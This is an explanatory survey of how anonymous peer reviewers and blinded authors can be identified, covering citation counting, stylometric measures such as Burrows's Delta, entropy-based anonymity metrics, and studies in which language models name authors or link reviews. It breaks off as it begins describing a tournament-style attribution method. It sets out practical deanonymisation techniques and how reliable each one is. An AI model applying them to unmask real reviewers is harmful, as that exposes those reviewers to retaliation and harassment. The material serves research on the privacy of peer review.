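# Can language models identify the people behind anonymous peer review?

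## What anonymous review conceals and how a loss of anonymity is measured

In peer review, journals, conferences and funding bodies ask independent experts to judge a piece of research before they publish it or pay for it. Most venues hide the reviewers' names from the authors during review, and in many fields they also hide the authors' names from the reviewers. Deanonymisation means recovering a withheld name. Colleagues have always done some of this by guessing, and for two decades researchers have built software that does it from a paper's reference list or writing style. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the attempt nearly effortless. Gloire and Mitra (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* that a reviewer who would never put real effort into detective work can now run a query in seconds.

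### Forms of blind review

The forms differ in who knows whose name during review. The table follows NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for journals, but restores the older "blind" names.

| Form | Author knows reviewer | Reviewer knows author | Editor knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open identities | yes | yes | yes |
| Single-blind | no | yes | yes |
| Double-blind | no | no | yes |
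| Triple-blind | no | no | no |

NISO itself writes "anonymized" for "blind", to avoid a term that some readers find ableist. Research on deanonymisation has mostly kept "double-blind".

People use "open review" both for review under real names and for review whose reports the venue publishes. The F1000 platform does both, publishing reports that the reviewers have signed. Many large computer science conferences publish the reports, the submissions and the authors' replies without names, often while the review is still running. This gives strangers a lot of anonymous text to analyze. Keeping the reports private helps against strangers, but a paper's authors receive its reviews anyway, and they have the strongest motive to find out who wrote them.

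Hiding authors' names is meant to keep reviewers from favouring a paper because it comes from a famous researcher or a rich university. Hiding reviewers' names protects them and lets them be candid. A junior researcher can call a senior colleague's paper weak without worrying about who will sit on the next hiring committee. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, describe a failure of this protection at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. During the review cycle for its 2026 meeting, a flaw in the reviewing platform exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total. There were then reports of attempted collusion, harassment, intimidation and bribery aimed at reviewers.

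The two protections also last for different lengths of time. An author's name needs to stay hidden only until the decision, since the published paper will carry it, but a reviewer's name is supposed to stay hidden permanently. The review sits in an archive while tools for identifying its writer improve. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran 2026 models on reviews that people had written for a 2020 conference.

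Even without language models, many authors lose their anonymity by posting the manuscript as a preprint, presenting it in talks to likely reviewers, or advertising it on social media. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues note that experienced researchers in small fields can often guess which group a submission came from.

### Four tasks behind one question

"Who wrote this?" can mean several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, and a success rate on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

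In closed-set attribution, the attacker has a list of candidates that includes the true author. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) formally defines the task as picking the most likely author of a target text *t* from candidates *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, given some texts that each candidate is known to have written. Gloire and Mitra use a simpler version. They give their models a title, an abstract and five names, one correct and four distractors, which are wrong candidates added to test the method. A reviewer with a few hunches about who wrote a paper is in a similar position, except that the hunches may all be wrong. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey, uses the term "open-class problem" for cases where the author may not be on the list. A method for these cases must also detect when the author is missing.

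In open-world attribution, a model must name a text's author without a list of candidates, so the answer could be any writer. Desai and colleagues set this task by giving a model one text, with no writing samples and no web access.

Linkage means showing that two texts come from the same person, and it needs no name at all. Wang and Luo exploit the fact that big conferences now often require authors to review. Somewhere among the anonymous submissions, then, there is often a paper by the very person who wrote a given anonymous review. If an attacker can match the two, the review's anonymity lasts only until the paper appears with its authors' names on it. Privacy researchers saw the general danger early. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, warn in a footnote that style, favourite phrases and repeated grammatical errors can tie messages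 together even when nothing else does. (The authorship literature also speaks of verification, a yes-or-no decision on whether a particular known person wrote a text. It is linkage with one of the two names already filled in.)

A model can also narrow a list of suspects without settling on one. Gloire and Mitra formalise this as a "suspect set", built by ranking the candidates by the probability the model gives them and adding names from the top until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a model gives five candidates 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%. At a threshold of 50% the suspect set has two people, and at 90% it has four. Narrowing can still expose a reviewer, because an attacker rarely starts with no information. Someone who already knows that the reviewer works in Germany may need only a shortlist to identify them.

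### The anonymity set, in bits

All four tasks attack the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the author given the available evidence. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the idea in 1988 for a scheme that hides who sent a message. Pfitzmann and Hansen stress that the set depends on who the attacker is and what they know. The same review may have an anonymity set of thousands for a stranger but only three for a former colleague. Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that attackers do not forget, so the set for any given text can shrink but cannot grow.

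Anonymity can be measured by counting the people who could be the author, but these counts are awkward to compare, so researchers usually take logarithms. If *N* people are equally likely to be the author, the attacker lacks log₂ *N* bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the group in half. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calculates in a primer that picking one person out of everyone on Earth takes about 33 bits.

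Reviewers start with far less cover than that. The 2020 conference that Desai and colleagues studied, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), supplied reviews by 3,342 people. For an attacker who has the list of those people and no other clue,

log₂ 3,342 ≈ 11.7 bits.

So twelve good questions would be enough. In the linkage task of Wang and Luo the candidates are papers, and the median review has 414 of them in its pool:

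log₂ 414 ≈ 8.7 bits.

If some method cuts the 414 papers to 10, and the right one is certainly among the 10, it has removed

log₂ 414 − log₂ 10 = log₂ 41.4 ≈ 5.4 bits,

which leaves about 3.3. Papers are not people, though. If each of the ten has four different authors, forty suspects remain, or 5.3 bits.

The word "certainly" carries a lot of weight there. Take a shortlist of 10 that contains the right paper only 60% of the time. The attacker then has to spread 60% of the probability over ten papers and 40% over the other 404. For uneven cases like this Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed using entropy, a measure from information theory:

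*S* = −Σ *p*ᵤ log₂ *p*ᵤ,

where *p*ᵤ is the probability that candidate *u* is the author. They read *S* as the number of further bits the attacker needs for a definite identification. When everyone is equally likely it comes out as log₂ *N* again. For the 60% shortlist it comes out at about 6.4 bits, so the shortlist has removed roughly 2.3 bits and not 5.4.

Because entropy is an average, it can also obscure a high risk to one person. Suppose there are 1,024 possible reviewers, one of whom has a 50% chance of being the author while the other 1,023 share the rest equally. The entropy is about 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely reviewers. Doubling the pool to 2,048 adds half a bit but leaves the most likely reviewer at 50%. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the same point about what they call "likely suspects", noting that a system can offer strong anonymity overall and almost none to a particular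 person.

To score a method on a text whose author is known, Wang and Luo turn the measure round. If the method gives the true candidate *c*\* the probability *P*(*c*\*), the information gained is

*I* = log₂ *N* + log₂ *P*(*c*\*).

Blind guessing among *N* candidates gives the right paper a probability of 1/*N* and scores zero. With 414 candidates, a method that gives the right paper a probability of one in ten scores 5.4 bits. A method that is confidently wrong scores below zero, because the attacker would have done better by guessing blindly.

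### Accuracy, chance and precision

Most papers report a simpler measure, top-*k* accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first *k* guesses. Top-1 accuracy is the share in which the first guess is right. These scores can't be interpreted without the chance rate, which is the score that random guessing would get.

Wang and Luo report that a random top-10 list would contain the right candidate 5.3% of the time, averaged across their pools. For the median pool, which has 414 candidates, the chance rate is 10 in 414, or 2.4%. The average is higher because the pools range from 17 to 1,181 papers, and a few very small ones raise it. In a pool of 17, ten random picks include the right one 59% of the time.

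Comparisons with people should also be checked against chance. Gloire and Mitra asked twenty graduate researchers to judge five machine-learning papers each, with five candidate authors per paper. Their first choice was right in 11% of cases, while picking at random would be right in 20%. If the hundred judgements were independent, random guessing would score 11 or lower about once in eighty tries. More likely, something steered the participants towards the wrong names; perhaps they favoured the best-known expert on the list. Either way, 11% is a poor measure of how well a good human guesser can do. The paper's headline is that a language model did nearly four times as well as the participants, which is about twice as well as chance.

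Suspect sets also need a baseline. At the 50% threshold, the participants' sets held 1.94 names on average and contained the true author 22% of the time. The same number of names chosen at random would have contained the author 39% of the time.

An attacker can't tell from any of these figures whether to trust a particular answer. That requires measuring precision, the share of the names a method gives that are right, and allowing the method to give no name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) pair precision with recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly names. Requiring more confidence before acting on an answer usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the paper reports recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%.

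A method that is right in 30% of cases can be more dangerous than one that is right in 50%, if its confidence shows which answers are likely to be correct. Suppose two methods are each given 100 anonymous reviews. Method A names someone every time, always with the same confidence, and is right 50 times. Method B is right 30 times, but it marks 32 of its answers as confident, and 29 of those are correct.

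| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Answers marked confident | none | 32 |
| Right among the confident ones | – | 29 |
| Precision when the attacker acts | 50% | 91% |

An author who wants to take revenge on a reviewer gets a guess from method A that is about as likely to be wrong as right, and would have to be reckless to act on it. Method B gives no usable answer for 68 of the reviews, but its identification of 29 reviewers is almost certain. A method can expose reviewers even if its stated confidence is inaccurate. If answers marked "25% sure" are right nine times in ten, anyone who has tested the method on texts of known authorship can treat them as 90% sure.

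The comparison holds only for an attacker who minds being wrong. Someone willing to harass people on suspicion will do more damage with method A, half of it to people wrongly identified. Someone who can easily check each name would also prefer method A, because it produces fifty hits.

Confidence of this kind predates language models. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) matched anonymous writing against 100,000 candidate authors by style alone. Their software's first guess was right about 20% of the time. When they let it decline to answer, precision rose to over 80% while recall only halved. In a batch of 1,000 texts, answering every time would give about 200 right names and 800 wrong ones, while the option to decline would give about 100 right names and at most 25 wrong ones.

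Precision is also limited as a measure because it depends on how many of the texts have an author on the method's list. A method might correctly name 60% of the authors on its list, name no one for the other 40%, and wrongly name someone for 5% of texts whose author is not on the list. If it is run on 1,000 texts and every author is on the list, all the names it gives are right. If only 100 of the authors are on the list, it gives 60 right names and 45 wrong ones, a precision of 57%. If only 10 are on the list, about one name in nine is right.

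Lermen and colleagues assume in most of their experiments that a match always exists, and they vary this assumption in a separate analysis. They concede that their test profiles are probably easier than average, so recall may be too high. But they argue that the rate of false accusations should carry over to the real world, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. That seems plausible for the false-positive rate, but precision falls as matches get rarer even when the false-positive rate stays the same.

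### Where the bits come from

A text can reveal its writer through its references, especially to the writer's own work; its topic, including the methods the writer favours and the problems they treat as important; and its style, from punctuation to hedging. A model can also draw on parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights during training, which here means whatever it has retained of a person's published work. In open-world attribution without web access, this knowledge has to supply both the list of candidates and the writing samples for comparison.

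Adding up the bits from each source can overstate the total, because the sources may overlap. In EFF's example, a birthday is worth 8.5 bits and a star sign 3.6, but the two together are still worth 8.5 because the birthday determines the sign. References and topic overlap in much the same way, because a paper on a narrow problem mostly cites other papers on that problem.

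## What a paper's references and topic reveal about its authors

Venues that hide authors' names usually ask authors to remove their names from the first page and describe their earlier work in the third person, so that "we showed" becomes "Smith showed". But Smith's earlier papers still appear in the reference list, where anyone can count how often each name comes up.

### Counting citations

In 2003 Hill and Provost, in *The Myth of the Double-Blind Review?*, measured how well such a count identifies a paper's authors. They took 29,514 high-energy physics papers from an archive released by the organisers of a data-mining contest. They tried to identify who wrote the 12,387 papers submitted between 1999 and 2002, using only those papers' citations to other papers in the archive. The candidates were all 7,424 authors in the archive, and they counted an answer as correct if it named any one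 of a paper's authors.

One of their methods compares citing habits. For each author, the software tallies the papers they have cited, giving recent citations more weight. Given an anonymous paper, it ranks authors by how closely their tallies match the paper's reference list. The top-ranked person was one of the paper's authors in 26% of cases, and the top ten included at least one of them in 54%.

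A much cruder method did better. It ignores everyone's history and simply picks the author whom the paper cites most, which was right 37% of the time. Hill and Provost then improved it by giving more weight to obscure references. If the archive holds *N* papers and *c* of them cite a given work, a citation to that work counts

log(*N*/*c*).

Everyone in a field cites the classics, but the person most likely to cite a rarely cited paper is its author. So in an archive of 20,000 papers, a citation to a work cited by three papers is given about three times as much weight as a citation to one cited by a thousand. With these weights, the first guess at a paper's author was right for 40% of papers, and for 45% of those that shared at least one reference with an author's earlier work. Random guessing would be right for far less than 1%.

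Self-citation is this informative because research is cumulative. Someone writing the fifth paper of a project has to cite the first four, while a rival might cite one or two. In a later collection of papers from many fields, Bauersfeld and colleagues found that 10.8% of references were self-citations, or about four in a list of forty. Papers rarely cite anyone else that often, and counting citations points to the wrong person mainly when a paper relies heavily on one other person's work.

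Hill and Provost also ran the habit-matching method with all self-citations removed. The share of correct first guesses fell from 26% to 14%, and the share of top-ten lists with a correct name fell from 54% to 35%. So about half of the method's first-guess accuracy came from self-citation, and the rest came from people's tendency to cite the same work by others repeatedly.

### Adding the text

*What You Submit Is Who You Are* (Payer, Huang and colleagues, 2015) offers an explanation for that tendency. A thorough literature search takes a long time, so authors may do it once for a new topic and reuse the results, including the gaps.

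Their own software combined references with the text. They trained it on 3,516 papers from 17 computer science conferences and tested it on 378 papers from 2012, the last year in the collection. There were 1,405 candidates, each with at least three papers in the collection. The software used three kinds of evidence:

- writing style, such as the frequency of each letter and of function words like "of" and "the"
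- topic, meaning the words in the title, abstract and conclusion, with rarer words weighing more
- citations, including how often the paper cites each candidate

Using style alone, the top guess was right for about 29% of papers, compared with 23% using citations alone and 18% using topic alone. Training one classifier on all the features did no better than using citations alone. Payer and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier for each kind of evidence and then learned how much weight to give each one. With this method, the top guess was right for 39.7% of papers, and the top ten guesses included an author for 65.6%.

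The learned weights show how much references and topic overlap. When the software had citations, it gave the topic classifiers little or no weight. When Payer and colleagues removed the citations, it gave topic much more weight, but its accuracy fell to 26.1%. That is slightly worse than style alone, perhaps because the combined version had to set aside half of its training papers to learn the weights.

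Counting self-citations also has a ceiling. About 30% of the test papers cited none of their own authors, so no amount of counting could have identified them. (Some authors had made statistics unnecessary. Payer and colleagues found authors' names in the hidden data of 532 out of 5,477 PDF files, where the software that produced the files or their figures had left them.)

In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2023), Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They used DistilBERT, a small model that can take in only about 512 words at a time, so they cut each paper into chunks, had the model score every candidate author on every chunk, and averaged the scores. A second small network used a count of the surnames in the reference list, and a final layer combined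 the two networks' outputs.

Their data came from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. The largest full test had 2,070 candidates, each with at least 100 papers on arXiv. The software correctly identified an author for 73.4% of papers.

| Study | Evidence | Candidates | Known papers per candidate | First guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Provost | citations | 7,424 | no minimum | 40% |
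| Payer and colleagues | style, topic, citations | 1,405 | under 3 on average | 39.7% |
| Bauersfeld and colleagues | full text, cited surnames | 2,070 | about 80 on average | 73.4% |

Bauersfeld and colleagues also ran ablations, which are repeat runs with part of the input removed. These are the results for the 2,070 candidates:

| Input | First guess right |
|---|---|
| References without self-citations | 43.3% |
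| First 512 words | 49.7% |
| References | 54.3% |
| First 512 words and references | 60.5% |
| Whole text | 70.0% |
| Whole text and references | 73.4% |

The references-only version, which used only a list of surnames, picked the right person out of 2,070 in 54.3% of cases. Without self-citations, it still did so in 43.3%. The paper's introduction gives the benefit of self-citation as up to 25 percentage points, but the largest measured gap is 11. The 25 looks like a relative figure, since 54.3 is 25% more than 43.3.

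However, the references added only 3.4 points when the whole text was available. In a smaller test with 226 candidates, the text alone scored 85.6%, and the text and references together scored 81.1%. Software that has the entire paper gains little from self-citations, though they are a strong clue for someone who has little else to go on.

I would not put too much weight on the 70% for text alone, because these were ordinary preprints and not anonymised submissions.

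Bauersfeld and colleagues removed each paper's title, its authors' names and any line with an email address. They don't list a step for removing the acknowledgements, which usually name grants and colleagues. A surname left in the text can still serve as a clue. They argue that leftover names would not matter because DistilBERT's vocabulary contains almost none, but DistilBERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments and processes those.

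### Why prolific authors flatter the results

Software of this kind can only name people whose earlier papers it has, and it is more accurate when it has more of them. Hill and Provost's best method was right for 60% of papers by the most prolific tenth of authors, and for 85% of papers by authors with 100 or more earlier publications. Bauersfeld and colleagues later reported over 85% accuracy for researchers with more than 100 papers. The task is therefore easier when every candidate has a long publication list, even if there are many candidates.

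Bauersfeld and colleagues tested this by limiting the software to 25 papers per person, which reduced accuracy among the 2,070 candidates from 73.4% to 57.0%. When they enlarged the pool to 5,292 people, still with 25 papers each, accuracy was 56.4%. This suggests that a short publication record protects an author's anonymity considerably more than a crowded field protects a well-published author's. Even in the larger pool, everyone had put at least 50 papers on arXiv, so none of these tests covers a doctoral student with two publications.

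A student's supervisor may well be on the list, though, and one name is usually enough to identify the whole group. Payer and colleagues' style classifier identified the most productive author for 23% of papers and at least one author for 28%.

Other choices also made it easier to identify people within the pools. Because several people can share a name, Bauersfeld and colleagues grouped each name's abstracts by subject and dropped any name whose abstracts fell into more than one group. This removed between a fifth and more than half of the authors, depending on the dataset. Some of those will have been single researchers who work on two unrelated subjects, and topic would fail to identify them.

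Payer and colleagues dropped every paper that had no author with at least three papers in the collection, which was 26% of the papers their software could read. Including them would lower the software's accuracy from 39.7% to roughly 29%, because it would not name an author correctly for any of them.

Bauersfeld and colleagues also split their papers into training and test sets at random. The software could therefore learn from papers that came out after the one it had to identify, including follow-ups with nearly the same introduction. A real reviewer can draw only on earlier papers. Hill and Provost, like Payer and colleagues, used only earlier papers, which is one reason their lower figures can't be attributed to weaker methods alone.

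All of these tests used published papers as stand-ins for submissions, so they may overstate or understate how easily a submission's authors can be identified. Hill and Provost suggest that submissions may be easier to identify, because their reference lists don't yet include papers that reviewers asked for. But authors who want to stay anonymous can cut self-citations before they submit.

### How often reviewers guess correctly

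For real submissions, the best evidence comes from asking reviewers. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three 2016 conferences on software engineering and programming languages (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI) to state on the review form whether they thought they knew who an author was and, if so, to name that person.

Across the three conferences, 628 of 2,819 reviews contained a guess, and about 484 of those named at least one author correctly. The guesses had a precision of 77%, but only 17% of all reviews named an author correctly. Every paper had at least three reviewers, so the share of papers with at least one correct guess was higher, at 25% for ASE, 44% for PLDI and 50% for OOPSLA.

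Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than other reviewers, but their guesses were not reliably more accurate. At PLDI, 13% of the papers accounted for 40% of all guesses, which suggests that some authors hid their identity badly or could not hide it.

These figures may understate what reviewers knew, because the question was optional and reviewers with a strong suspicion could leave it blank. Le Goues and colleagues think this risk is small. They also disclose that they ran the review processes at these conferences and support double-blind review.

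PLDI accepted 6.8% of the papers on which no reviewer guessed an author, 22.3% of those with at least one correct guess, and 25.0% of those on which every guess was wrong. If recognising a famous author helped a paper, wrong guesses should have helped less, unless reviewers were equally impressed by the famous author they wrongly named. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to associate work they admire with researchers they know, and so are more likely to guess an author when they already want to accept the paper. At ASE, guessing made no difference to acceptance.

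Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, asked a similar question at a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, where authors were free to post their papers online. Of the 451 reviews in the main analysis, 24% came from reviewers who said they knew who the authors were, for instance from a talk or a preprint, 19% from reviewers with "a reasonable guess", and 56% from reviewers with no idea. Shah did not check the guesses, but if the answers are honest, reviewers more often learned the authors' names from outside the paper than worked them out from its contents.

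Studies in other fields give a similar range. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*, a study of a Finnish medical journal, reports that reviewers in earlier research recognized authors in up to half of cases, often through self-citation or familiarity with the authors' work.

### Identifying authors from a title and abstract

When ASE reviewers explained their guesses, they mentioned the paper's topic 75 times and an obvious giveaway, such as a reference to the authors' previous work or their code, only 31 times. Gloire and Mitra tested how well a language model can use a paper's topic to identify its authors when it has no references.

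Gloire and Mitra ran their five-name test on two models, using only the titles and abstracts of more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. The right answer was normally the paper's last author, who in many fields leads the group. The four wrong names were either random researchers from any field or people who had published on similar topics. They found the latter through two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and OpenAlex seems to have produced the closer matches.

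The table shows how often the first choice was right and how the suspect sets did at the 50% threshold. The last column is the share of cases in which the same number of randomly chosen names would include the author.

| Who ranked the names | Distractors | First choice right | Names in suspect set | Set includes author | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | random | 68.5% | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36% |
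| Qwen2.5-72B | Semantic Scholar | 42.3% | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39% |
| Llama 3-70B | Semantic Scholar | 40.4% | 1.83 | 57.7% | 37% |
| Llama 3-70B | OpenAlex | 37.0% | 1.78 | 51.5% | 36% |
| Twenty graduate researchers | similar topics | 11% | 1.94 | 22% | 39% |

In their text, Gloire and Mitra give the average suspect set for the OpenAlex distractors as 2.78 names, which must be an error. Their results table gives 1.78 at this threshold, 2.78 at the next one up and 2.00 at the one after that, but a suspect set can't shrink as the threshold rises. If 2.78 were right, random sets of that size would include the author 56% of the time, and the model's 51.5% would be worse than chance.

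The ranking results are consistent with this. Llama ranked the right author first in 37.0% of cases and in its top two in 54.2%. The 51.5% for sets averaging 1.78 names falls between those figures, as expected. The models therefore beat chance with every type of distractor, although the margin was only 16 percentage points against the closest matches.

The comparison with people is much less reliable. The graduate researchers ranked the true author first less often than chance, and last in 39% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Twenty researchers guessing at random would not produce these results.

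One possible cause is tied scores. Participants gave each candidate a confidence score, and some probably gave several candidates the same score, perhaps zero. If the analysis listed the true author after everyone with an equal score, it would produce this kind of result. Gloire and Mitra do not explain how they handled ties.

At the three 2016 conferences, real reviewers were right in 77% of their guesses, without any list of names. They guessed only when they had a reason to, and the conferences had picked them for their knowledge of the subject. Gloire and Mitra note that senior scholars might do better than their participants.

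Measured in bits, the models' advantage over chance is small. Five equally likely candidates amount to 2.3 bits of uncertainty. With the Semantic Scholar distractors, Qwen ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, second in 19%, third in 15%, fourth in 12%, and fifth in 12%. An attacker who has only that ranking still faces about 2.1 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.2. The reduction is about 0.9 bits with random distractors and 0.1 with those from OpenAlex. An attacker who also used the model's confidence scores could learn somewhat more.

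This does not make topic a weak clue, because choosing five specialists on the same problem already uses most of the information that topic provides. The experiment measures only how much the remaining information helps. The random distractors better show how useful topic can be, since the model can rule out a biologist when the paper is about machine learning.

Gloire and Mitra attribute the remainder to framing, the way researchers choose and pose their problems. For example, two people might both work on image classification, but one cares about reliability and the other about speed. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate framing from writing style, because abstracts also carry some of their author's style. Having another model rewrite the abstracts first would have helped to separate the two.

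If the last author is usually better known than the distractors, a model could also beat 20% by always picking the most familiar name. Gloire and Mitra partly address this by repeating the test, once with each paper's most published author as the right answer and once with its least published. The suspect sets held about two names in both cases, so chance would be about 40%. They included the most published author 54% of the time and the least published 52%, so fame can't explain the whole effect.

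The result for the least published authors is a little puzzling, though, because some of them must have had few earlier papers for a model to learn from. Perhaps the names themselves gave clues. If an abstract describes patients in Brazil and only one of the five candidates has a Portuguese name, a model can make a good guess without knowing anyone's research. Testing the models on the same lists without the abstracts, and again with invented names, would show how much of the accuracy comes from such shortcuts.

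The difference between fields may have a similar cause. At the same threshold, the suspect sets included the author for about 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. Gloire and Mitra suggest that medicine may have more distinct subfields, which would make the distractors easier to rule out. If so, the gap is due to the distractors on the lists as much as to any greater risk to medical authors.

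Another concern is that the models had already seen the papers, with their authors' names, during training. Gloire and Mitra chose papers dated January 2024 or later and say both models' training data ends in 2023. They cite documentation from Llama's developer, Meta, for its cutoff, but only a discussion thread in the developers' code repository for Qwen's. Alibaba did not release Qwen2.5 until September 2024, so the model's training data could include some of the test papers.

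They also removed papers that had appeared on arXiv before 2024, and a manual check of 200 of the remaining papers found one with an earlier version elsewhere. Memorised papers are unlikely to account for much of the result, mainly because Llama, whose cutoff is better documented, scored within two points of Qwen on the same kind of list.

Both models are more than two years old, and they needed a list of names to choose from. When Gloire and Mitra first let models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Desai and colleagues have since found that Claude Fable 5.2 can do this without a list. It named at least one author of 46% of arXiv papers published after its training cutoff.

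## Linking anonymous reviews by writing style and expertise

A peer review gives an attacker fewer clues than a paper does. It is usually a few hundred words long, rarely has a reference list, and takes its topic mostly from the paper under review. The remaining clues are the reviewer's writing style and the expertise shown in the criticism. An attacker can use both to match a review with other anonymous texts by the same person, such as their other reviews or their own submission to the conference.

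### From a text to a vector

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features that people produce mostly without thinking. These are usually function words, such as "the", "of" and "however", because writers need them whatever the subject. Software can also measure punctuation, sentence length, British or American spelling, or short sequences of letters, which reflect word endings and typing habits.

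The software turns the counts for each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. If it tracks 150 words, each vector holds 150 numbers, each giving one word's share of the text. "The" might make up 6% of a text and "however" 0.2%, so if the shares were compared directly, proportionally small changes in "the" would swamp large changes in "however". The software therefore converts each share into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that word's average across all the texts.

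Burrows's Delta, a simple and widely used method, does this for the most frequent words in a collection. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* defines the distance between two texts as the mean absolute difference between their z-scores:

Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ |*z*ₖ(*A*) − *z*ₖ(*B*)|,

where *n* is the number of words tracked. The candidate with the smallest distance is the best match.

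As an invented example, suppose reviewers use "however" for 0.20% of their words on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, and "the" for 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

| Text | "however" | z-score | "the" | z-score | Delta | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous review | 0.40% | +2.0 | 5.2% | −1.0 | – | – |
| Candidate A | 0.35% | +1.5 | 5.6% | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
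| Candidate B | 0.15% | −0.5 | 6.4% | +0.5 | 2.00 | −0.95 |
| Candidate C | 0.30% | +1.0 | 5.6% | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Candidate A is the closest match by Delta. The last column gives cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. By that measure the closest match is candidate C, who has both of the anonymous writer's habits in the same proportion but at half the strength. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that newer versions of Delta are more accurate because they ignore length. They attribute this to differences in authors' overall patterns of overusing and underusing frequent words, which matter more than how extreme those patterns are or how often an author uses any single word.

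The example also shows why short texts are difficult. In a 400-word review, one "however" is 0.25% of the text, so adding or deleting one changes the z-score by 2.5.

### Why topic contaminates style

Even function words vary with the subject. A review of a mathematical proof will probably contain more "if" and "then" than a review of a clinical trial, whoever writes it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* cites Mikros and Argiri, who examined several style features that should in theory be independent of topic and found that many varied with it.

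One example comes from the Federalist Papers, the classic test case for stylometry. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote these essays in the 1780s, and the authorship of some is disputed. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) re-analysed them and found that Jay's essay on the powers of the Senate stood apart from his others, which are on different subjects.

Conversely, if each author in a test collection sticks to one subject, software that only recognises subjects will appear to recognise authors. One remedy is to mask the content. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes a tool called POSNoise, which replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their part of speech and leaves function words and punctuation in place. This also removes a writer's favourite adjectives and verbs, which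 are surely part of their style.

Another remedy is to test software on topics absent from its training data. But *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that supposedly different topics often overlap, so software can do well on such a test while still relying on subject matter.

A paper's topic can both help and mislead an attacker trying to link reviews to a person. Different people's reviews of the same paper will share much of their vocabulary, and one person's reviews of different papers may share little. But conferences send people papers in their own field, and specialists tend to raise the same technical concerns repeatedly. An attacker has no reason to care whether a match comes from style or expertise, but the difference matters to reviewers who want to stay anonymous, because they can change their wording much more easily than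 what they know.

### Early experiments on reviewers

In *Herbert West* (2011), Nanavati, Taylor and colleagues considered an attacker who has served on conference programme committees, the groups that review submissions. Committee members can usually see who wrote each review, so over the years the attacker can collect reviews by known colleagues.

The software counted single words and sequences of two or three words, giving more weight to those that were rare in the collection. It then used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word or sequence as independent evidence and picks the reviewer for whom the combined evidence is strongest. Telltale features included the misspelling "particularily", frequent use of "Lastly," and headings such as "Pros :".

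The candidate lists had only 9 to 23 people. For reviews by 16 graduate students, software trained on 80% of the text identified the reviewer about 85% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. It did poorly on one of two real conferences, where reviews averaged only 217 words. Accuracy there improved considerably after Nanavati and colleagues dropped the seven reviewers with fewer than 2,500 words on record.

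The students' results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had read the class reviews looking for linguistic habits to use as features. The features also reflected topic. One student's distinctive phrases included "slowdown factor", which sounds more like the subject of a paper than a habit of speech.

Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024), in *AIDBench*, used language models instead of these methods and did not require known writing samples. The models had to decide whether two texts had the same author, or find the texts in a set that had the same author as a given text. The paper cites peer review as a motivation, but the only reviews in its data are film reviews from IMDb.

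Wen and colleagues' most informative test used columns from *The Guardian*. Pairs by the same author were always on different topics, and pairs by different authors were always on the same topic, so judging by topic would give the wrong answer every time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4-turbo found about half of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it called matches were correct (its precision). Its precision was 90% on blog posts, where topic was not controlled for. When only a quarter of the *Guardian* pairs were true matches, its precision fell to 46%. GPT-3.5-turbo and Kimi, a Chinese model, scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

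The models also did better when they could use topic. GPT-4-turbo was asked to find machine-learning papers by the same author as a target paper, in a set from five authors. Its first choice was right 70% of the time with a general instruction and 53% of the time when it was told to ignore topic. Each figure is based on only ten target papers, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

### A tournament among 2,000 reviews

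Huishuai Zhang, who helped create AIDBench, then worked with Lirui Zhang on real peer reviews. For *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026), they collected 147,367 anonymous reviews from the 2023 to 2025 ICLR conferences. Given one review, their method searches for others by the same person.

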